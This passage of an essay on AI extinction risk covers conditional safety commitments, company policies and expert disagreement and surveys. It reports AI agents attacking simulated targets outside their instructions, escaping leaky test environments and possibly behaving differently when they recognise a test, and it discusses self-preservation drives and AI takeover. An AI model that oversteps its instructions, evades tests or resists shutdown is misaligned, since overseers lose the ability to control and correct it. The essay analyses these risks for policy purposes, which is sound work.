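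Chernobyl produced a faster international response. Within five months, governments had adopted a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They negotiated it through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. AI has no equivalent agency. An AI disaster in 2027 might create the same political will, but governments would first have to agree on who should organize the response.

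Hinton's hope also depends on a disaster large enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from, which nobody can arrange. If criminals used AI to cause the power cut, leaders might respond with better cyber defences for the grid and do nothing about loss of control. If the disaster makes governments panic, they may adopt whichever measure is available, which is a good reason to prepare a sound one beforehand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that the political will for it does not exist, but want the text to be ready when leaders decide to act.

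### When decisive evidence would come too late

A catastrophe may also come without any usable warning. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (TIME, 3 October 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that decisive evidence may come too late.

Researchers can check whether a present-day model lies about its mistakes or breaks out of a test, but they most want to know whether a far more capable system would still accept human control when it no longer had to. The only conclusive test would be to build such a system and put it in a position to refuse, and if it did refuse, people might already have lost control. Weaker models provide useful evidence, but sceptics can always question whether it applies to stronger ones.

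If this is right, a scientist who will support restrictions only after conclusive proof will in effect never support them in time. That alone does not justify any particular restriction. Almost any technology could be dangerous in a way that nobody can test beforehand, so scientists still need specific reasons to think AI is dangerous. They can point to what the agents did in 2026 and to the difficulty of explaining why models behave as they do.

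Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train a dangerous model, and that setting a limit too high could be disastrous. They therefore propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps) and having authorities approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover any new model trained with more than about a quarter of that.

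A made-up example illustrates the downside of such caution. Suppose the smallest dangerous training run is equally likely to be 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ operations, and that all larger runs are dangerous too. If governments ban runs of 10²⁷ and above, there is a 50% chance that they still permit a dangerous run. If they ban runs of 10²⁵ and above, they permit no dangerous runs, but on average they forbid 1.5 of the four sizes unnecessarily. People who think extinction is a real possibility will accept this loss, while those who expect useful medicines from the larger models may not.

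A low limit on computing power soon becomes less cautious, because better methods let developers get more out of the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable over time, potentially much more capable, so they would also restrict research into better methods. Scientists who want only a cautious limit on computing power may find that they also have to argue for limits on what their colleagues can study, which would lose them support among the people they need to persuade.

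The World Internet Conference agrees that people do not understand well enough what could trigger a catastrophe, but it recommends milder measures. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance, and keep the ability to take back control of a system or shut it down.

### How a conditional commitment works

In a conditional commitment, people agree in advance to take a specific action if a specific sign of danger appears. Yudkowsky's essay contains an early form of this idea. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he imagined astronomers spotting an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years. He thought anyone who proposed doing nothing yet should have to produce a schedule of what to do and when.

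Consider a promise about recursive self-improvement. Hinton told Channel 4 News that developers should not enter that stage without strict rules and reliable safety mechanisms. To turn this into a commitment, the parties have to settle five things:

1. **The sign.** They describe what would count, precisely enough that they could not argue about it later. "AI automates research" is too vague. "AI completes most of the company's month-long research projects without human help" is better, although someone still has to define a project and what counts as help.
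2. **The test.** They choose how to look for the sign and how often. The test has to be hard enough that models don't reach the top score long before the danger, and the testers have to allow for models that recognise a test and behave differently.
3. **The verifier.** Somebody has to run the test or check the result. A company that checks itself has a reason to find that the sign has not appeared.
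4. **The action.** The company says what it will do, such as stop training until outsiders have approved its security. It also says what would allow it to restart.
5. **The penalty.** The company loses something if it breaks the promise. This could be its reputation, a contract, or money under a law.

The sign has to come early enough to allow for delays at every stage. If a company tests every three months, outside reviewers take four months to check the result, and the safeguards take six months to install, a sign that appears just after one test could go unanswered for thirteen months. METR's work on Anthropic's risk report suggests that four months is realistic for the review. Reviewers therefore need to look for a weaker sign that comes earlier, or the company has to prepare its safeguards before any sign appears.

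Scientists can start the technical work of designing a sign now. *Security Mindset Fire Alarms and Trigger Signatures* discusses which useful alarms people could build with present knowledge, and which features would let them act in time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed surveying AI researchers about what their personal fire alarm would be. Another suggested also asking how much warning it would give. A researcher who named "AI that can do my job" might then realise that this alarm would give very little warning.

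### The case for agreeing in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made the best-known case for these promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His main example was a model that could help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction. If a developer's model could do this, the developer would promise to have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and to delay the model if the safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky argued that such promises would let companies prepare for serious risks without slowing AI down unnecessarily.

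People can agree to the promise without agreeing about the risk, which is part of its appeal. Suppose the promised action would cost a company $1 billion. A sceptic who thinks the sign has a 5% chance of appearing would expect the promise to cost $50 million, while a moratorium today would cost the full billion. A scientist who puts the chance at 60% can sign the same document and get protection in the cases that worry her. If a sceptic refuses to name any sign, she learns that better evidence may not change his mind.

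Agreeing early also reduces embarrassment. Grace suggested that someone who says calmly, "I'm not worried, but I'll leave if the alarm goes off," can leave later without seeming afraid. A minister who has already promised to act on a particular test result can do so without having to declare an emergency. The scientists who asked for the promise also risk less credibility, because they have not predicted when the sign will appear and will not have been wrong if it never does.

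But a conditional commitment protects people only from dangers that the chosen sign would reveal. If the parties choose a test of biological knowledge and the harm comes from AI agents that escape their controls, the commitment doesn't help. It may make things worse by allowing a government to say that it has dealt with the problem.

### How companies kept or changed their promises

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a prominent conditional commitment, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models' capabilities. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, including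 the one METR reviewed.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone while others were close behind, it might only hand the lead to a company that took fewer precautions. But if two companies adopt the new condition and are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if both see the sign and would prefer that both stopped. The promise therefore doesn't apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skip precautions.

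Anthropic later did more than the new wording required. In the summer, six months after dropping the general pledge, it paused some of its riskier training. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed three steps. Mediafax reports that Anthropic committed to the first, admitting outside evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. That step would provide verification, but it would not specify what action to take or set a penalty for failing to take it.

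OpenAI's commitment concerned hacking. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High threshold and a more serious one called Critical. The April 2025 version requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking on 5 February 2026. On 7 August, it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and it began releasing the model two days later.

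OpenAI deserves some credit for declaring that its own product had reached the most serious level, "Critical", when it could have tried to avoid this by disputing the test results. It also kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the widely released version refuses advanced hacking requests. But reaching the threshold led to restrictions on use, not a halt. OpenAI reached Critical seven months after it first reached High, so outsiders had little time to consider what it should do at the next level.

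OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. On 28 September, almost four weeks after the release began, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of an earlier version of Astra without its hacking safeguards. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attacks were simulated. OpenAI may have seen the results before they were published, but the public could not have used them to judge the decision to release.

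A company can weaken a commitment without openly breaking it, by redefining the threshold as models approach it or deciding that a result is inconclusive. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. New rules may well be stricter, and a company should correct a threshold that turns out to be badly chosen. But if the company can change the warning sign, the test for it and the promised response on its own, sceptics and worried scientists have little reason to rely on the commitment.

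Tests can also stop working as models improve. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer difficult enough. By then, a commitment to act at a threshold of 40 hours would have had no working test. Whoever writes such a commitment therefore has to fund harder tests in advance and say what happens if none is ready. A cautious rule would assume the threshold has been reached until somebody can show otherwise.

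A law can fix some of these weaknesses, because it binds competitors equally and a company can't rewrite it. Khaama Press reports that Hinton has called for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require developers to show before release that a model's benefits outweigh its harms. Such an agency could act as the verifier and impose the penalty. Unless its powers began before release, it would not help with models that a company is still testing or uses only internally, and the July attack happened during a test. The agency would also take years to set up, so scientists who want it working when the next sign appears would have to push for it before then.

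## Why prominent researchers disagree and what has changed sceptics' minds

Hinton wants a regulator to guard against a danger that Yann LeCun does not believe in. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for the work on neural networks that led to today's AI. LeCun knows the technology as well as they do, so ignorance can't explain his disagreement. Scientists who want to win over leading sceptics before acting together need to know what the disagreement is about and whether anything could settle it in time.

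### Where leading researchers stand

People in AI use "P(doom)" for the probability that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. Hinton recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). He expects AI to become more intelligent than people and can think of very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Bengio worries that companies are building agents that pursue goals before anyone knows how to make those goals safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists estimates of 20% for Bengio and 46% for Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback.

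Christiano is less of an outlier than he appears in the list. His figure, published in 2023, was for the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, whatever the cause, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, close to Bengio's number.

LeCun's estimate on the same list is below 0.01%. He said in an interview that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. LeCun blamed the companies for testing their agents in leaky environments and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

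Eleven days later in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, as Park (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces existing human knowledge. He expects progress to come gradually in many fields, so he thinks superhuman AI cannot appear suddenly. He also thinks developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

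LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial reason to stress their limits. TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja* reports that in the spring he advised people not to listen to chief executives on the other side, because they gain by making their products sound powerful. These motives are a reason to check everybody's arguments, but they don't show who is right.

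Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have set out a fuller case against alarm. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society but to remain a tool that people can control without drastic policies. In a May 2026 article in their newsletter, now named after the essay, they favoured resilience, meaning stronger defences throughout society, over attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think rival states can match the best systems within months. They object less to voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. Their objections therefore apply much more to immediate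 restrictions than to building the capacity to act later.

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor republished an older essay in AI as Normal Technology, with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster needs either relevant past cases or a reliable theory. Insurers have records of past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Nobody has anything similar for extinction by AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at predicting unique catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that governments would be limiting people's freedom based on numbers those governments can't explain. They don't accuse anyone of trying to mislead, and Narayanan himself advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

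Recht (2026) is harsher in *The Doom Franchise*. He compares the forecasts to *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and to the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, which he thinks made similar fears seem more rigorous than they were.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument against using an unexplained 10% risk estimate to justify a moratorium. The argument does not show that the risk is low, and it applies to LeCun's 0.01% as much as to Hinton's 10%. They also accept that concrete evidence may come too late. Their objection applies to *p* in the decision model as well, which is another reason to prefer measures that are worthwhile even if *p* is low.

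### Four kinds of doubt

Sceptics give roughly four kinds of reasons: the danger is far off, the supposed mechanism is wrong, people can fix the problem as it appears, or other harms matter more. Sceptics don't sort their reasons this way themselves, and LeCun's remarks contain something of all four. The sorting is useful because different evidence would answer each kind, and some of that evidence could arrive much sooner than the rest.

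Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, mainly doubts the predicted timing of the danger. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do "anytime soon" but found his account of the companies disturbing and plausible, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Measurements of how fast AI is taking over AI research would answer this doubt, and they can be made before the danger arrives. METR's work at Anthropic is an early example.

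In the abstract of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* report that they largely agree about the next few years. They expect AI to behave mostly like a normal tool until strong AGI arrives, if it does. They think existing benchmarks will probably be saturated by 2028 while AI continues to fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. If both sides expect the same things until strong AGI arrives, we can't use ordinary progress before then to judge which side is right about what follows.

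Prominent researchers disagree about recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects it to begin within 2 to 10 years and to make most arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this disagreement "paradigmatic", and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also think a middle ground is hard to find. The start of self-improvement would be the most informative evidence, but on the AI Futures Project's view it would leave very little lead time.

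Other sceptics reject the proposed mechanism for catastrophe, so they think no amount of progress in AI would produce one. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones, and that his own argument requires only that this trend continue past the human level. But killing everyone might still be hard for a very intelligent system.

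Researchers at RAND examined that difficulty in 2025 for nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but concluded that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), one of them, Michael Vermeer, says that extinction forecasts are better understood as "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. Marcus adds that most of the worried AI researchers know very little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster starting.

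Researchers can test parts of the mechanism now. They can measure how much a model helps with each step in making a pathogen. They can also test whether agents try to escape from a well-built test environment, which would answer LeCun's complaint about leaky ones. As Irving argued, nobody can safely test the last part of the mechanism, whether a system capable of taking over would do so. But evidence about the earlier parts could change some sceptics' minds in time.

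LeCun also thinks people can fix the problems as they appear, and calls the summer's incidents "totally preventable". The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he takes the Hugging Face attack as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and considers such harm entirely avoidable. The best test of this view is whether companies' repairs still work as models improve. OpenAI's failure in September is some evidence against the view, because it came weeks after the company had paused training to strengthen its controls. A sceptic can reply that the company caught the problem and nobody was hurt.

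A longer run of failed repairs would be more persuasive if the failures worsened gradually enough for people to notice the pattern. If capabilities jump, or if a system learns to hide its failures, the first failure that nobody can repair may come with little warning. LeCun's confidence in repairs therefore depends on his belief that progress will be gradual.

Some critics put other harms first. A Los Angeles Times columnist thinks talk of extinction distracts people from job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

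These critics' objection is partly about priorities, so better evidence about extinction would not fully answer it. Someone can accept a 1% risk of extinction and still think that Congress should deal with unemployment first. But researchers can already study whether concern about one harm reduces concern about another, and whether a proposed rule would favour large companies. Organisers can also choose measures that address both sets of worries, such as giving inspectors access to AI companies, where they could check for dangerous capabilities and for harms that people are suffering now.

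### What surveys of experts add

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find the causes of these disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that humans could turn it off, and that others had overstated the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table gives average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

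| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

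The groups differed little on whether AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, but far more on whether people could turn it off and how far away AGI was. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so a few different answers could have changed these results.

Field also asked about concepts from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those familiar with it were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those familiar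 with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from real disagreement. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about AI safety. His own experiment gives little support to the unfamiliarity explanation. He assigned each participant one of four short texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the texts had a statistically significant effect on participants' views. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but unfamiliarity can't explain the scepticism of critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who have studied the arguments for years.

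The most encouraging result for organisers is that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These people might support more research or better testing even if they would never sign a call for a moratorium.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also found that experts need not choose between catastrophic and everyday harms. In late 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts thought that, if organisations carried on as they were, 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Among the risks rated most severe, AI with dangerous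 capabilities had the highest estimated chance, at 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards, the estimates stayed above 10% for AI with dangerous capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion of financial damage as a "catastrophe", which is much smaller than extinction. Their figures are averages, so a few very worried experts can pull them upwards. The study is evidence that many specialists expect serious harm soon, but it can't settle the argument between Hinton and LeCun.

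Forecasts of extinction itself still differ widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group of nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. It also cites a tournament in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on ordinary questions, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. AI specialists in the same tournament put it at roughly 3%, according to Saeri and colleagues. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but that the wide spread shows how "clueless" everyone is.

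The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried to narrow the gap. In a study published in 2024, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They discussed their reasons at length, but neither group moved much towards the other.

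The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. Scientists who wait for the two sides to agree before acting together could still be waiting in 2030.

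### What has changed people's minds

Newcomers are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

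Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 7 raised it and 1 lowered it. Of the 10 who considered themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. But only two experts changed their estimates, so the fact that both lowered them could easily be chance.

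We can learn little from the event about persuading sceptics, because the typical attendee already put the risk at around 50%. Attendees answered the second survey straight after hearing the case for alarm, and some may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody checked whether the change lasted, and the speaker helped write the study.

Surveys give some idea of how AI researchers' views have changed. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey with a median of 10%, in which a quarter of researchers answered 1% or below and a quarter answered 25% or above. Different wording, rather than growing concern, may explain the higher median. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked some researchers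 about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, even though this danger is narrower and should have received a lower number.

Surveys that repeated the same question suggest less change. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely the long-run effect of human-level AI was to be "extremely bad", and the median answer was 5% each time. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, and the median date by which AI would have an even chance of doing every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Different people answered each survey, but new capabilities seem to have changed researchers' views about when such AI would arrive much more than their views about how dangerous it would be.

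Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds about how soon AI might match or surpass people. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. The arguments about losing control of AI had been available to both men for years, but models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, were new.

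LeCun saw the same models and did not become worried. The likely reason is that Hinton and Bengio had mainly doubted that the danger was near, and better models could prove them wrong. LeCun also doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence and believes that people can design AI to be safe, and an impressive language model doesn't refute either belief. This explanation fits what the three men have said, but it was made after the fact from three famous cases, and Hinton and Bengio are famous partly because they changed their minds.

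The incidents of 2026 did not change LeCun's mind either. In the spring, he called predictions of doom destructive and wrong and described AI as one more set of useful tools. In October, after the Hugging Face attack, he said much the same. Newport interpreted the attack similarly. Two critics are too few to generalise from, and the incidents may have had more effect on researchers who were undecided. Saeri and colleagues questioned their panel in late 2025, so asking the same people again would show whether the incidents changed their views.

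On this evidence, new capabilities are what most likely changed experts' minds, while arguments have worked mainly on newcomers. No incident has yet converted a prominent sceptic. This evidence is weak because it comes from small or self-selected groups and a few well-known people. But it suggests that further progress could persuade colleagues who share Marcus's doubts about timing, though by then there would be less time for measures that are slow to implement. Colleagues who share LeCun's doubts may not be persuaded even then.

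## What public disagreement does to a joint warning

If LeCun and researchers who think like him are unlikely to change their minds in the next few years, they will probably publicly contradict any joint warning issued in that time. How much this matters depends on what listeners conclude from the disagreement, which may differ from what they should conclude.

### What a reasonable listener should conclude

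Waiting for the experts to settle the question makes little sense here, because they probably won't settle it soon and a lot could go wrong in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants barely moved towards each other after long discussion, and companies are still building more capable systems.

Nate Soares, by contrast, argues that disagreement is itself a reason to act. He compares AI to a bridge that nobody would send traffic across while its engineers argued about whether it would collapse.

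Arithmetic supports him. Suppose one group of experts puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% and another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks the worried group is only 10% likely to be right. The listener should still put the risk at about 1.6%. To get it below 0.2%, the listener would have to be more than 99% sure that the worried group is wrong, and few outsiders have grounds for that much confidence.

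The bridge comparison makes the decision look easier than it is. Drivers can usually take another route, and engineers who fear a collapse can show their load calculations. With AI, experts also disagree about how much harm a long pause would do. Someone who thinks a moratorium might lead to many deaths by delaying medicines can use Soares's reasoning against it. A split among experts is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't settle which measure a government should adopt.

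### Pooling the estimates

A listener can also combine the experts' estimates into one number. Suppose that 60% of experts say 0.1% and 40% say 15%. The ordinary mean is

*0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 15% ≈ 6.1%*

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability to odds (0.1% is 1 to 999, and 15% is 3 to 17), multiply the odds together with each group's share as the exponent, and convert the result back:

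*(1/999)^0.6 × (3/17)^0.4 ≈ 0.0079, or a probability of about 0.8%*

The median expert says 0.1%. The same opinions therefore give three answers, and the highest is about sixty times the lowest.

Suppose a government thinks a moratorium is justified if the risk is above 5%, compulsory outside testing if it is above 0.5%, and incident reporting if it is above 0.05%. The mean supports all three measures, the geometric mean supports only testing and reporting, and the median supports only reporting. The case for a moratorium therefore depends on the choice of formula, even though the evidence about AI is the same each time.

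Each rule suits a different kind of disagreement. The mean is appropriate if one group has roughly the right theory and the listener doesn't know which, because there is then a 40% chance that the risk really is 15%. The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert has seen different evidence about the same question. It also gives the same result whether experts who all learn the same new fact update their estimates before or after pooling them. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues found that a method based on the geometric mean beat the simple average on questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

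Those were questions on which forecasters could learn from experience. On extinction, the geometric mean is very sensitive to differences that nobody can measure.

| Estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% say 0.1%, 40% say 15% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| 60% say 0.01%, 40% say 15% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 6.0% |
| 60% say 0.1%, 40% say 30% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 12.1% |

If the sceptics change their estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the geometric mean falls by three-quarters, yet no sceptic could explain how they know the risk is one in ten thousand rather than one in a thousand. If even one expert answers exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because it depends almost entirely on the highest estimates.

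The mean seems the better choice for AI, because Hinton and LeCun hold different theories about the same published evidence. But it depends on the 60/40 split, which in turn depends on whom the organisers count as an expert. If they invite fewer safety researchers and the worried share falls to 20%, the mean drops to 3.1%, which is too low to justify the moratorium. Incident reporting is justified under every rule in the example, so its supporters don't need to agree on a formula.

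### Huang's objection and Hinton's reply

Pooling estimates assumes that the numbers are meaningful. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, disputed this for Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that when Ezra Klein asked him about the estimate on a New York Times podcast in September 2026, Huang said it was "not grounded on science" and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He also thought such warnings did harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college.

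In a Guardian interview published on 13 October, Hinton replied that he was not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. He said that a few years ago people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents communicating with one another as science fiction (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He added that if AI takes over, people will not get a second chance.

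Huang is right that no scientific method produced the 10%, and Hinton doesn't claim otherwise. In August he had told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess", and he called the figure a "gut feeling" in an interview described in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. But Huang's own claim that there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 has no better basis. Hinton answered that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before (Geo News, 2026). He also pointed out that Huang wants to sell more chips, but that motive doesn't make Huang's complaint less valid.

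Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters of extinction have no past cases to rely on. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, goes further and argues that any estimate of the risk from technology ought to start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. The essay concedes that the past is a limited guide. Taken literally, the rule is also too strong, because under Bayes' theorem no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. A very low starting point is reasonable, which leaves the question of how far the evidence on AI should move it.

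Huang and Hinton could both be right, because Huang's 0% covers the years to 2030 and Hinton's 10% to 20% covers the coming decades. News outlets made the comparison harder by describing Hinton's figure in different ways, so someone who hears them all can't tell which outcome it refers to. Scribner gave it as the chance of societal collapse, NDTV Profit as the chance of catastrophic harm, and Constantin as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

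In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, Hinton explains that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious. That is sensible in conversation, but it makes pooled estimates less reliable, because expressions of concern are combined as if they were measurements. Scientists issuing a joint warning can avoid some of this trouble by naming the outcome and period they mean, describing any probability as a judgement, and keeping it separate from what they have measured, such as how often a model attacks targets outside its instructions.

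Hinton does not accept that the lack of a precise figure is a reason to keep quiet. The Chinese news site Sina reported on 1 December that he had answered Huang again, saying that silence would be the irresponsible choice for researchers who believe AI may threaten human survival.

### What audiences do conclude

Psychologists have studied how people respond to news of scientific agreement, mostly about climate change. They typically tell one group that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, tell another group nothing relevant, and compare the two groups' responses.

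In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments that told people about the scientific consensus on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, which puts the average person who saw it above about 71% of those who didn't. It raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to put the average person above about 55% of those who didn't see it.

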